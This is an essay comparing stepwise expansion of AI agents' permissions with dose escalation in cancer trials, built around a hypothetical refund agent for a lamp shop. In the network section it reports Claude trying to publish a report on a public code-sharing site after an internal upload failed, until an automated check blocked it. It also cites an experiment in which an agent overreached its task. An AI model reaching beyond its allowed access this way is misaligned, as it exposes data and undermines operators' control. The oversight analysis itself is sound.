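# Raising AI agents' permissions step by step: a comparison with dose escalation in cancer trials

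## AI agents' permissions and how cancer trials raise a dose

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions as well as answering questions. It might run code, send messages, fill in web forms or pay for things. What it can do depends partly on the model and partly on the people who run it, who choose which tools to connect, how much money it can spend and how long it works unsupervised. They can start with few permissions and add more as they see how it behaves. Cancer researchers have worked on a similar problem since at least the early 1970s. When a new drug is first given to people, nobody knows what dose they can tolerate, so doctors start low, watch for harm and raise the dose by a rule written in advance. Each practice has its own literature, but no published work appears to compare the two in full.

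### What an agent may do

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes agents as compound software systems that contain at least one AI model and take actions in an environment, such as a computer with a browser and a file system. Agents carry out those actions through software called tools, such as browser control or a calculator.

An agent's permissions are the things its operators allow it to do, and four settings cover most of them. Tool access is which tools the agent can use. An agent that helps with email, for example, may have a tool for drafting replies but none for sending them. Spending authority is how much money the agent can spend without asking, such as fifty dollars an order for an agent that restocks an office kitchen. The unsupervised horizon is how long the agent works, or how many actions it takes, before a person checks its work. For an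 agent that sorts family photographs, that could be ten pictures or a whole night. Network reach is which systems the agent can connect to. An agent that files invoices might have access to one shared folder, the company's whole network or the open internet. A permission level is one combination of the four settings, and it corresponds to a dose level in a drug trial.

Capability, meaning what the model could do if nothing held it back, is separate from all of this. A model that can write a convincing letter to a bank can do so with or without a tool for sending mail. Feng and colleagues base their essay on a similar distinction. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement, and they argue that developers choose this level, so it need not rise just because models improve. An agent with excellent test scores has little autonomy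 if it must consult its user before every action, while one that can call only a calculator has a great deal if it runs in the background all day, doing sums nobody checks. (They use "agency" for the capacity to act intentionally, which shrinks when the agent has few tools.) To illustrate the choice, they imagine giving the same research request five times to an agent whose model and tools stay the same. Only the user's part varies, from doing the planning to being able only to switch the agent off.

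These are sketches, not experiments, but operators can clearly change an agent's permissions while holding the model fixed, which is why permissions can be compared to a dose. But the same permission lets a stronger model do more. A tool for running code, for example, adds far more to the abilities of a model that can find security holes than to those of one that can barely program. A restriction can also reduce risk less than it appears to. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that earns money on its own with one that needs a simple approval from its user, and judge the risks similar. They mean this as a criticism of company safety policies that consider only whether an agent can finish a task alone, but it applies equally to an operator who counts a required click as a safeguard.

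Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent, so by their definition an agent that constantly consults a second agent has low autonomy, even if no human reads the exchange. Such consultation doesn't end the unsupervised horizon, which lasts until a person looks at the agent's work.

### A drug's first trial in people

A phase I trial is the first test of a new drug in humans, usually healthy volunteers. Cancer drugs are too toxic to give to healthy people, so phase I cancer trials enrol patients whose cancer has not responded to standard treatment (Saxena, Rubens and colleagues, *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials*, 2022). Most of these patients hope the drug will help them, which is a reason to be less cautious with the dose. Rubinstein and Simon explain in *Phase I Clinical Trial Design* that raising the dose too fast exposes patients to excessive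 toxicity, while raising it too slowly leaves them on doses too weak to help.

Investigators base the starting dose on animal tests. The dose that kills one mouse in ten, scaled by body surface area, roughly predicts the most that humans can tolerate. Rubinstein and Simon describe the usual practice of starting patients at a tenth of that scaled dose, which leaves a safety margin. For about 20% of some 90 drugs, mouse data alone did not predict the human limit safely, so investigators check a second species, usually dogs in America and rats in Europe. *S9 Nonclinical Evaluation for Anticancer Pharmaceuticals* (2010), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), uses a tenth of the dose that is severely toxic, rather than lethal, to 10% of rodents. Under the same guidance, investigators should also expect the first dose to have some pharmacologic effect, since doctors would learn very little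 from a dose that was safe but too small to do anything.

Patients take the drug in rounds, such as a week of treatment followed by three weeks of rest. The National Cancer Institute's dictionary entry *course of treatment* calls each round a cycle and the whole series of cycles a course. Trial designers use "course" more loosely, and *Accelerated Titration Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials in Oncology* (Simon, Freidlin and colleagues, 1997) uses it for a single round. That meaning matters here because the standard rule for raising a dose depends on what happens in the first round.

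Doctors then grade whatever went wrong by severity. The current scale is the National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025), which runs from 1 to 5 for each of a long list of conditions. Grade 1 is mild and needs no treatment. Grade 2 is moderate and may interfere with tasks such as shopping or cooking. Grade 3 is severe enough to put a patient in hospital but not immediately life-threatening. Grade 4 is life-threatening, and grade 5 is death. For anemia, a blood test determines the middle grades: hemoglobin between 10 and 8 grams per decilitre is grade 2, and below 8 is grade 3. The scale covers anything bad that happens around the time of treatment, whether or not the drug caused it. Simon and colleagues grouped grade 1 with no toxicity because doctors find it so hard to tell a mild drug effect from the effects of the illness.

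A dose-limiting toxicity is a side effect bad enough to count against raising the dose further. Investigators define it before the trial begins, and the definition varies between protocols, as Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu note in *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials* (2009). The usual threshold is grade 3 or worse, according to Li, Zhou and Yan (2024), in *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, but deciding on exceptions takes a good deal of judgment. Rubinstein and Simon exclude a grade 3 shortage of neutrophils, a kind of white blood cell, if the patient has no fever or infection. In the sample protocol wording of Case Western Reserve University's *Dose Limiting Toxicities (DLT)* (2018), a grade 4 fall in neutrophils, hemoglobin or platelets is dose-limiting, but investigators record a grade 4 fall in lymphocytes, another white cell, and carry on. That wording also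 includes any listed event "possibly related" to the drug, so an event can count against raising the dose even if its cause is uncertain. It makes sense to settle these definitions early, because investigators who have just watched a patient fall ill, and who want their trial to continue, are badly placed to decide what counts.

The maximum tolerated dose is the highest dose at which dose-limiting toxicity stays below a set rate, conventionally about a third of patients. In Europe and Japan, the term can instead mean the lowest dose at which toxicity reaches that rate. Le Tourneau and colleagues call this usage a misnomer because patients do not tolerate that dose. Researchers there recommend the next lower dose for further testing, so both conventions lead to about the same recommended dose.

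### Three patients at a time

Investigators usually look for the maximum tolerated dose with the 3+3 design. They treat a cohort, a group of patients who start at the same dose, and wait for one course of treatment to end before enrolling anyone else. Simon and colleagues give the steps that follow.

| Patients with a dose-limiting toxicity | What happens next |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | Three new patients start one level higher |
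| 1 of 3 | Three more patients start at the same level |
| 1 of 6 | Three new patients start one level higher |
| 2 or more, of 3 or of 6 | The rise stops; three more patients start one level lower, unless six have already had that dose |

Suppose three patients at level 4 complete their first course without a dose-limiting toxicity. Three new patients start at level 5, and one develops severe diarrhea, which counts as a dose-limiting toxicity. Three more start at level 5 and have no serious trouble, so the next three start at level 6, where two end up in hospital. Level 6 is therefore too high, and level 5 becomes the maximum tolerated dose because only one of the six patients who took it had a dose-limiting toxicity.

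Investigators choose the levels in advance as well. By convention the first step doubles the dose, and later steps add 67%, 50%, 40% and then 33% each time. From a starting dose of 1, the dose rises to 2, 3.3, 5, 7, 9.3 and 12.4. If the mouse prediction holds and the human limit is near ten times the starting dose, five or six steps are enough to reach it. Rubinstein and Simon give the same number of steps and add that the prediction often fails.

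A clean cohort proves less than one might hope. If the true chance of a dose-limiting toxicity at some dose is *p*, then three patients in a row escape it with probability (1 − *p*)³. At *p* = 55% that is still 9%, so three clean patients establish, with about 90% confidence, only that the true rate is below 55%. One toxicity among three patients leaves the rate almost wide open: Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, put the 95% confidence interval at 0.8% to 90.6%. With the second group of three included, the chance of moving up from a dose is

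(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² × (1 − *p*)³

where the first term covers three clean patients and the second covers one toxicity followed by three clean patients. A dose with a 10% toxicity rate passes 91% of the time, and a dose with a 60% rate passes 8% of the time. In between, the rule is not far from a coin toss. A dose that harms exactly a third of patients passes about 43% of the time.

The gradual climb makes up for some of this, because a trial reaches a very toxic dose only by passing the doses below it, and each of those is another chance to stop. Drawing on simulations with a wide variety of dose-toxicity curves, Rubinstein and Simon estimate an 85% to 90% probability that the chosen dose has a true toxicity rate within a wide range, roughly 10% to 45%. Jaki and colleagues conclude that rules of this type "cannot be recommended", partly because the decision at each dose uses nothing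 the investigators learned at the others. They also suspect that the rules are still used simply because they are easy to explain. Li and colleagues found that about 74% of dose-escalation trials published from 2020 to 2022 still used the 3+3 design, down from 88% in an earlier review.

Under the standard design, investigators normally raise the dose only for new patients. A patient who has a dose-limiting toxicity drops one level for the next course, and everyone else stays at the same dose. The first three patients may therefore spend the whole trial at a tenth of the dose that mouse studies suggested they could tolerate. Le Tourneau and colleagues list four drugs that later won approval, among them gemcitabine and oxaliplatin, whose first trials combined the traditional design with intra-patient escalation, meaning a higher dose for the same patient in a later course. They caution that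 this can mask harm that builds up over time, since a patient who falls ill at level 5 may also be reacting to the doses received at levels 3 and 4. The accelerated titration designs proposed by Simon and colleagues deliberately allow intra-patient escalation.

### From doses to permissions

An operator supervising an AI agent also has to avoid moving too fast or too slowly, and some of the trial procedure looks easy to borrow. Defining serious harm before the first day and stopping when a written rule requires it don't depend on biology. People with untreatable cancer may accept the one-third rate of serious harm, but no company would keep an agent that wired money to the wrong account in one run out of three. Small cohorts also usually miss rarer failures. An agent that does serious damage in one run out of a hundred will get through three runs cleanly 97% of the time.

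The reason for raising the dose may not apply to agents either. Investigators looked for the highest tolerable dose because, with the older cell-killing drugs, they expected more drug to do more good. With many newer, targeted drugs, according to FDA's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024), a dose below the maximum may work about as well with fewer side effects. About half of the recent trials that Li and colleagues reviewed never reached a maximum tolerated dose. Feng and colleagues similarly hold that more autonomy does not by itself make an agent better. The standard trial design also gives each higher dose to new patients and avoids raising it for existing ones, whereas an operator will often want to widen the permissions of an agent already at work.

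## How accelerated titration works and what it costs patients

Accelerated titration is a family of trial designs that move through the low doses quickly. Investigators start with one patient at each level, may double the dose from one level to the next, and may give a patient who is doing well a higher dose in the next course. Simon and colleagues proposed it to put fewer people on weak doses, shorten trials and learn more about how much patients differ. Their evidence came from simulated patients, which they generated for four competing designs using a model fitted to the records of 20 real trials of nine drugs.

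### The four designs

In all four designs, each dose level is 40% higher than the one below it, so going up two levels roughly doubles the dose (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96). Simon and colleagues number the designs 1 to 4, but descriptive names are easier to tell apart.

| Design | New patients at each level | Early steps | What ends the fast phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, standard | Three, or six after one dose-limiting toxicity | 40% | No fast phase |
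| 2, single-step | One | 40% | One dose-limiting toxicity or two grade 2 toxicities in patients' first courses |
| 3, double-step | One | About 100% | One dose-limiting toxicity or two grade 2 toxicities in patients' first courses |
| 4, cautious double-step | One | About 100% | One dose-limiting toxicity or two grade 2 toxicities in any course |

When the fast phase ends, two more patients start at the same level and the trial continues as an ordinary 3+3 with 40% steps. As an extra precaution, Simon and colleagues count grade 2 toxicity, but they wait for a second case because a single one may come from the illness instead of the drug. Dancey, Freidlin and Rubinstein (2006), in *Accelerated Titration Designs*, add another safeguard to the cautious double-step design. After the first grade 2 toxicity, doubling continues only if two other patients have taken that dose or a higher one without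 moderate toxicity.

A separate rule sets the dose of each patient already in the trial. In the standard design, that dose never rises. In the other three designs, a patient's dose rises for the next course if the last one caused nothing worse than grade 1 toxicity, stays the same after grade 2 toxicity, and falls after a dose-limiting toxicity. During the fast phase of the two double-step designs, the patient's dose rises by two 40% steps at a time but falls by only one. A patient who has a dose-limiting toxicity after going from 100 mg to 196 mg therefore drops to 140 mg, not to the 100 mg she is known to tolerate.

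### A model of toxicity

Simon and colleagues could not simply replay the old trials, because investigators had chosen those doses under other rules. They needed a formula for how a patient might react to a dose that nobody had given her. For each patient and each course, theirs produces a number *y* for the severity of the worst side effect:

*y* = log(*d* + *aD*) + *b* + *e*

Here *d* is the dose in the current course. Because of the logarithm, every 40% step in dose adds the same amount to *y*, about 0.34.

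*D* is the total dose from all earlier courses, and *a* sets how much of it still counts. If *a* is zero, earlier doses make no difference. In two of the 20 trials *a* came out at 0.24, so a patient in her third course at an unchanged dose would react as if the dose were 48% higher. Only three of the trials showed substantial carry-over from earlier doses.

*b* is the patient's own sensitivity to the drug. The computer draws it once from a bell curve and keeps it for all of that patient's courses. *e* is the variation in how the same patient reacts to the same dose on different occasions, so the computer draws a new value for every course.

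Three thresholds turn *y* into a grade. Below the lowest threshold, toxicity is at most mild. As *y* passes each threshold, toxicity becomes moderate, then dose-limiting, then life-threatening. The distance between thresholds measures how much warning a drug gives. In one trial of chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide, the dose has to rise by seven and a half 40% steps to get from the start of moderate toxicity to the start of life-threatening toxicity. In a trial of cyclopentenylcytosine, one 40% step is enough.

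The fitted values raise a problem for intra-patient escalation, which treats one good course as grounds for a bigger dose. In 14 of the 20 trials *e* varied more than *b*, so the same patient differed more from course to course than patients differed from one another. In the chloroquinoxaline trial the standard deviation of *e* was 0.90, or 2.7 dose steps. A patient could easily tolerate one course and then react to the next, at the same dose, as if the dose had doubled. Simon and colleagues suspect that some of this variation reflects the difficulty of separating the drug's effects from those of the illness and other medicines, rather than biology. They expected less of it in trials that used titration from the start.

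### Twenty-six simulated patients

To illustrate the rules, Simon and colleagues simulated one trial under the cautious double-step design, using the values from the chloroquinoxaline trial. In this simulation, one new patient joins each time a course ends.

Patient 1 starts at level 1 and has no trouble. She moves to level 3 for her second course, just as patient 2 starts there. Both do well, so in the next round they move to level 5, the highest dose so far, and patient 3 starts there. Only one new patient starts at each level, but the cautious double-step design counts toxicity in every course, so it has data from three patients at level 5.

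The first moderate (grade 2) toxicity comes in patient 4's second course, at level 9, and she stays at that level. Patient 6 starts at level 11 and has the second case, which ends the fast phase. The trial has reached 29 times the starting dose with six patients. A standard trial with 40% steps would have needed at least 30 patients on the ten levels below level 11.

From here on, three patients start at each level, and each dose is 40% higher than the last. Escalation stops at level 15, where patient 19 has grade 3 toxicity and patient 22 has grade 4, both in their first course. Three more patients start at level 14. None has a dose-limiting toxicity there, so level 14 becomes the recommended dose.

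The individual records are less reassuring than that outcome. Five of the 26 patients had grade 3 or 4 toxicity, three of them only after their own dose had gone up. Patient 25 started at level 14 because two serious toxicities had closed level 15 to new patients. She had no trouble, so the rule for existing patients moved her up to level 15, where she had a grade 4 reaction. That rule depends only on the patient's own last course, not on what has happened to others at the next level. Her reaction also didn't affect the recommended dose, which depends only on first courses. This is one simulated run, and doctors in a real trial would probably have overruled the schedule, but they would have had to notice that the two rules conflicted.

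To test what investigators could learn from such data, Simon and colleagues also fitted the model to the trial's 26 patients and compared the estimates with the values used to generate the data. The estimates were mostly close. The suitable dose appeared to be about level 16 or 17 for a patient of average sensitivity, level 19 for a more tolerant patient and level 14 or 15 for a more sensitive one. It therefore differed roughly four- or fivefold between fairly typical patients. Any fixed dose would overtreat some patients and undertreat others, which is the best argument for adjusting the dose for each patient. The data were much less informative about carry-over. The estimate of *a* was correctly zero, but its 90% confidence interval ran up to 0.67, higher than the value in any of the 20 real trials.

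### What the simulations found

Simon and colleagues simulated 1,000 trials of each design for each of the 20 sets of values, assuming that all patients stayed for three courses. The table gives averages per trial, with each patient counted once, by their worst toxicity.

| Design | Patients | At most mild toxicity | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Share with grade 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.9 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.9 | about 18% |
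| Single-step | 24.4 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 3.0 | about 38% |
| Double-step | 20.7 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.3 | about 53% |
| Cautious double-step | 21.2 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.2 | about 45% |

All four designs were about equally good at finding the maximum tolerated dose, because they treat similar numbers of patients near it. The accelerated designs treat fewer patients at lower doses, where standard cohorts of three mostly confirm that a very small dose is harmless.

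Under the cautious double-step design, someone joining a trial would face a nearly one in two risk of serious toxicity, up from less than one in five. An investigator would see about two more serious toxicities per trial, 9.4 instead of 7.4. The risk per patient rises mainly because the trial has far fewer patients.

Simon and colleagues call patients with at most mild toxicity undertreated. The cautious double-step design has 18.5 fewer undertreated patients than the standard design, but it also has 18.7 fewer patients overall. The drop in undertreatment almost exactly matches the number of people who no longer enrol, and whether they are better off depends on what they do instead. The simulations also did not include tumours, so the definition relies on the assumption that a dose strong enough to help would have caused more side effects.

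### What each ingredient contributes

Accelerated titration combines single-patient cohorts, double steps and intra-patient escalation. Intra-patient escalation contributes least to the savings, although the name draws attention to it. Simon and colleagues also ran every design with and without it, and adding up their averages gives the following.

| Design | At most mild toxicity, own dose never rises | At most mild toxicity, own dose may rise | Grade 3 or 4, own dose never rises | Grade 3 or 4, own dose may rise |
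|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.3 | 19.3 | 7.4 | – |
| Single-step | 10.3 | 7.9 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| Double-step | 6.5 | 3.9 | 8.9 | 11.1 |
| Cautious double-step | 7.0 | 4.8 | 8.2 | 9.4 |

Accelerated titration needs fewer patients because it uses single-patient cohorts. Even without intra-patient escalation (raising a patient's own dose during the trial), the single-step design needs only about 24 patients instead of 40, and an average of 7.4 of them have serious toxicity, the same number as in the standard design. Intra-patient escalation raises that average to 9.2, so it accounts for the whole increase in serious toxicity. When Simon and colleagues added it to the standard design, the trial needed the same number of patients and cohorts as before.

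Only the double-step designs saved time by needing clearly fewer cohorts than the standard design. The single-step design needed slightly more, because it sometimes overshot and had to come back down. In the 26-patient example, five double steps replaced ten single ones. Jessen, Cornwell and colleagues (2023), in *An IQ consortium analysis of starting dose selection*, report that drug companies take 9.3 weeks on average to complete a cohort. At that pace, five fewer cohorts would save almost eleven months. Where patients are hard to find, needing fewer of them also saves time.

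Intra-patient escalation is fairer to patients who join early, who would otherwise stay near the starting dose. It also lets investigators see how much patients differ. Simon and colleagues nevertheless concluded that accelerated designs without it achieve most of the advantages "with little or no increase in risk", and they thought these versions especially attractive when animal tests suggest cumulative harm. An operator who widens the permissions of an AI agent already at work is doing something like intra-patient escalation, if a running agent counts as the same patient at all. In these simulations, intra-patient escalation reduced neither the number of patients needed nor the length of the trial, and it caused much of the extra harm.

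The averages don't show how much the results varied between drugs. Under the single-step and cautious double-step designs, the number of patients with grade 4 toxicity rose by one or less in 12 of the 20 trials, but by more than three in three trials. Those three had the steepest dose-toxicity curves, with only about one 40% step between the doses where moderate and life-threatening toxicity began. Waiting for a grade 2 warning works only if some dose reliably causes grade 2 toxicity and nothing worse. With a curve that steep, a double step can take a patient from no symptoms to life-threatening toxicity.

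Dancey and colleagues therefore recommend the design for drugs that belong to a familiar chemical class and cause harm that is reversible and easy to monitor. They advise against it when the dose-toxicity curve is steep, the damage is permanent or test animals have died for unexplained reasons. Nobody has measured the curve in people when a first trial begins, so investigators have to judge its steepness from animals and related drugs.

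### Results in published trials

Accelerated titration reduced undertreatment much less in real trials than in simulations. *"Classical 3 + 3 design" versus "accelerated titration designs"* (2009), published in *Investigational New Drugs*, analyzes 270 phase I cancer trials published between 1997 and 2008. Under accelerated titration, 46% of patients received less than the dose that investigators eventually recommended, compared with 56% under the 3+3 design, a modest reduction of ten points. In the simulations, the share of patients with at most mild toxicity, a different measure of undertreatment, fell from 58% under the standard design to 23% under the cautious double-step design. The accelerated trials also explored seven dose levels instead of five, but they enrolled no fewer patients, took no less time to recruit them and were no more effective.

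That gap disappeared in trials of targeted drugs. *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* (Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 84 first-in-human trials that had reached a maximum tolerated dose. The accelerated trials averaged 41 patients and the 3+3 trials 44. Both kinds treated about 20 patients below the maximum tolerated dose and about 10 above it.

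These comparisons probably understate the benefit of accelerated titration. The maximum tolerated dose was on average 22 times the starting dose in the accelerated trials, against 9 times in the 3+3 trials, yet the accelerated trials did not leave more people on low doses. However, Le Tourneau and colleagues suspect that investigators choose a fast design when animal tests show a wide margin between helpful and harmful doses, so the accelerated trials may have tested drugs whose doses were easier to raise safely. Neither review can separate the effect of the design from the reasons for choosing it.

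Part of the shortfall may come from how investigators used the design. Dancey and colleagues found 36 published trials of accelerated titration, with 911 patients. In 16 of them, investigators dropped intra-patient escalation. Some left the fast phase at the first toxicity of any kind, or continued afterwards with steps of 15% to 30% instead of 40%. Investigators also often chose an unusually low starting dose, which cancels some of the design's savings. Many real patients leave after one or two courses because their cancer has grown, so they miss the third course that every simulated patient received.

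The same 36 trials are the best available record of harm. In four of them, the fast phase raised the dose above the level that investigators later recommended. Thirteen patients died of toxicity, one of them at a dose set during the fast phase. Dancey and colleagues judged the safety acceptable, but they compared that one death with all 911 patients, which is too generous. The median trial had five patients in its fast phase, so the right denominator is about 180.

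Dancey and colleagues also cite a review of a decade of phase I trials in which 0.5% of patients died of toxicity. The 13 deaths among 911 patients in the accelerated titration trials are 1.4%, nearly three times that rate. The difference may not be due to the design, because the number of deaths is small and the two sets of trials tested different drugs. But Dancey and colleagues concede that a fast start may have led some trials to exceed the right dose by more later on, contributing to deaths after the fast phase.

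### Competing designs

By 2012 a regulator was insisting on this once aggressive design. In *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration*, Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues (2015) describe how the FDA rejected their trial plan and required a form of accelerated titration instead. The dose could never more than double, and after the first grade 2 toxicity it could rise by no more than 50% at a time. If a third of the patients at a level had dose-limiting toxicities, escalation had to stop, even if a statistical model recommended continuing.

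The rejected plan used escalation with overdose control. After each patient, a model updates its estimate of the maximum tolerated dose using all the trial results so far. The next patient receives the dose with an estimated 25% chance of being too high. In simulations that Rogatko and colleagues ran in response, this method consistently gave more patients a dose close to the true maximum. Accelerated titration did worst when the starting dose was already the maximum tolerated dose, with nearly half the patients having dose-limiting toxicities.

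The word "safer" in their title depends on that last case, which is rare. In a review that Jessen and colleagues discuss, 58 of 59 approved targeted drugs had a starting dose below the maximum. Across all the simulations, about 23% of patients under accelerated titration had a dose-limiting toxicity, while overdose control has a target of 33%. Overdose control's real advantage is accuracy. Rogatko, who helped to invent it, has an interest in the result, but the finding fits Jaki and colleagues' criticism of 3+3 rules. The simulations left out intra-patient escalation, so they can't show whether that part of accelerated titration is worth keeping.

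Labrenz, Edelmann and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of phase-I dose finding designs*, tested that part by simulating trials that open with a run-in stage of intra-patient escalation and then switch to a conventional design. The run-in made the trial more accurate and gave patients better treatment when the right dose was the highest on the schedule. If the right dose was lower, the run-in led to more overdosing and to a recommended dose that was too high. It made the most difference when followed by a 3+3 design, and the least with the continual reassessment method, which re-estimates the dose-toxicity curve as results come in. *Comparing intrapatient dose escalation to other dose-finding designs* (2021), a conference abstract with a similar comparison, suggests this is because the continual reassessment method can bring the dose down faster after an overshoot.

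So raising the dose within a patient helps when higher doses don't cause unacceptable toxicity. This is not rare in recent cancer trials, but investigators can find out whether it is true of their drug only by raising the dose.

One remedy is to make each patient's dose increases depend on other patients' results too. In *AIDE* (2023), by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, a patient moves up only if her own record and the other patients' records both look reasonably safe. Such a rule could have kept the simulated patient 25 at level 14. In simulations, Zhou and colleagues found the maximum tolerated dose with far fewer patients than conventional designs need. Dancey and colleagues had found a simpler version in a few protocols, which let nobody already in the trial take a higher dose until at least one new patient had tried it. They thought it cumbersome, but it helps show whether a bad reaction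 comes from the new dose or from the accumulation of earlier ones.

### How often investigators use it

Only a minority of trials use accelerated titration. Of the 270 trials published up to 2008, 10% used it. The 2021 conference abstract cites a later review in which 12 of 161 rule-based trials from 2012 to 2014 used it, or about 7%, and Jessen and colleagues give 13% for the first trials of the 59 approved targeted drugs. The 84-trial review gives a much higher figure, 42%, but it includes only first-in-human trials of single drugs, which the design is meant for. In the trials from 2020 to 2022 that Li and colleagues surveyed, the most common methods after the 3+3 were the continual reassessment method and the Bayesian optimal interval design, which compares the toxicity rate at each dose with limits calculated in advance.

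Statisticians are still working on the idea. Recent examples include *Dose-Escalation Trial Protocols that Extend Naturally to Admit Titration* (2025) and *TWICEBEE* (2026), a two-stage design with intra-patient escalation. Investigators who use accelerated titration have tended to make it more cautious. In *A Phase 1/2 trial of SRA737 (a Chk1 inhibitor) administered orally*, the dose could double from one single-patient cohort to the next, but one drug-related grade 2 toxicity in a first course was enough to bring in more patients, whereas Simon and colleagues had waited for two. *Protocol of a first-in-human clinical trial*, the plan for testing an antibody against colorectal cancer, also starts with one patient per level. Its fast phase ends at the first grade 2 event that the illness or another outside cause doesn't clearly explain, or at 800 micrograms, 16 times the starting dose, at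 the latest. Each patient's own dose stays fixed during that phase.

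## Describing an agent's permissions as a dose

A trial protocol gives doses in milligrams, so any reader can see that 140 mg is 40% more than 100 mg. An agent's permissions have no such number, so a rule for raising them in steps needs a written record that two people would read the same way, not just an operator's impression that the agent can do more this month than last.

A hypothetical agent handles refunds for an online lamp shop. It reads customers' complaints, looks up their orders and decides who gets money back. The shop can adjust the agent's tool access, spending authority, unsupervised horizon and network reach. Each of these needs a unit of measurement, and the written setting for each can understate what the agent can do.

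### Units for the four dials

For tools, the useful unit is the kind of action each one allows. The main divisions are between reading and writing, and between changes that are easy to undo and those that aren't. The refund agent only reads when it looks up an order. Marking a complaint as resolved is a change, but a clerk can reopen the complaint in seconds. Once the agent has sent money to a customer's card, the shop may never get it back. Safin and Balta (2026) point out in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that whether an action can be undone doesn't depend on who approved it. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) contrast a coding agent, whose changes can be reversed because the source-control system keeps earlier versions, with an agent that sends irreversible commands to an industrial chemical process.

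*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that look after computer services, gives the example of a read-only agent that starts choosing its own diagnostic queries. The agent becomes better at its job but gains no authority to change anything.

Reading data can do harm too. The 2026 paper *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes an experiment in which participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the day's goals. Some of the seven were things nobody had asked for, such as phoning an airport. In others, the agent used data it didn't need, such as bank activity it read to help with a trip budget. A clerk at the shop can reopen a complaint but can't undo the agent's reading of a customer's private letter. The record should therefore list the data each tool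 opens as well as the changes it can make.

Money has an obvious unit, but a limit needs a period as well as an amount. A cap of $40 per refund doesn't limit the total, and an agent could split a $120 refund into three. *Issuing for agents*, a guide from the payment company Stripe to giving agents their own cards, includes an example that combines a limit of $100 per purchase with one of $1,000 per month. A business can also restrict a card to certain kinds of merchant, such as airlines and hotels, or make it expire after one use.

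When limits overlap, Stripe applies the strictest, but spending can still exceed it because tips and fees may arrive later. In another example from the guide, a merchant gets approval for $75 and then charges $92. Operators should therefore count the money that leaves the account. Refunds aren't card purchases, but they can be limited in the same units. A refund limit also doesn't cover other ways of giving away the shop's money, such as store credit or free replacement lamps.

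The unsupervised horizon is harder to measure. An operator can measure running time or count actions, but neither reflects how much is at stake. In an example from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent takes 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two change anything outside, when it renames an account and sends a message to the wrong person. Most of the refund agent's actions are lookups, so the shop learns more by counting refunds between checks than by counting all actions. A high action count can also be a sign of trouble, since repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

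Human task time is a different quantity with a confusingly similar name. METR, an organization that tests AI agents, publishes "time horizons" for leading models. It times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human time, at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The time horizon measures how hard a task the agent can manage, and METR states that it does not measure how long an agent can act on its own.

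The two quantities can differ in either direction. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent may do in an hour of running time what would take a person most of a working day. But METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A refund agent that settles 200 five-minute complaints overnight is still doing five-minute tasks, although nobody has looked at its work since the evening. Time horizon estimates are also too rough to serve as a limit. METR (2026) estimates a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

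Network access has three broad settings: no connection, a list of approved sites, and the open internet. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that, after a series of incidents, OpenAI chose no connection for its most advanced models during training.

A list of approved sites suits an agent that deals with only a few outside systems, but one site can contain many destinations. A code-sharing site hosts both private and public projects, so an agent allowed to upload files there may be able to publish them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a related case inside the company. When the upload of a report to an internal drive failed, Anthropic's model Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and an automated check blocked it. For each approved site, the record should state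 whether the agent may send data or only read it, and who can see what it sends. An agent with no network connection of its own can still reach the internet through a tool such as web search.

### The refund agent's record

With these units, the lamp shop can write down one permission level.

| Dial | The refund agent's setting |
|---|---|
| Tool access | Reads complaints and orders, marks complaints as resolved, and sends refunds to the card that paid. Cannot write to customers, change orders or give store credit |
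| Spending authority | $40 per refund, $400 in any 24 hours, and $4,000 in total before the shop reconsiders |
| Unsupervised horizon | 20 refunds or four hours, whichever comes first |
| Network reach | The shop's order system and its payment company, and nothing else |

A cap of $60 would clearly be more than a cap of $40, and eight hours more than four. The record also shows that the daily limit matters most, because twenty refunds of $40 would come to $800 but the agent has to stop at $400. Raising the horizon to 30 refunds would not increase the amount the agent could lose between checks, although it could make mistakes with more customers. The wording "in any 24 hours" also matters, because a limit that reset at midnight would allow the agent to pay out $400 just before midnight and another $400 just after, within the same four hours.

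### Published scales

Several groups have published scales of agent autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares a number of them, including one adapted from the levels of driving automation, and finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. These benchmarks measure what an agent can do, regardless of what its operator allows.

Three scales come closer to describing permissions. Feng and colleagues rank agents by which of five roles is left to the user. In July 2026 Zheng and colleagues published the Allowed Autonomy Levels, which rank how much independence an organization allows an agent. They use a separate scale for capability. In May 2026 Safin and Balta proposed scoring autonomy and agency separately. They adapted their autonomy levels from Feng and colleagues' five user roles and added five levels of agency, meaning what the agent can perceive and affect.

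| Level | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Allowed autonomy (Zheng and colleagues) | Agency (Safin and Balta) |
|---|---|---|---|
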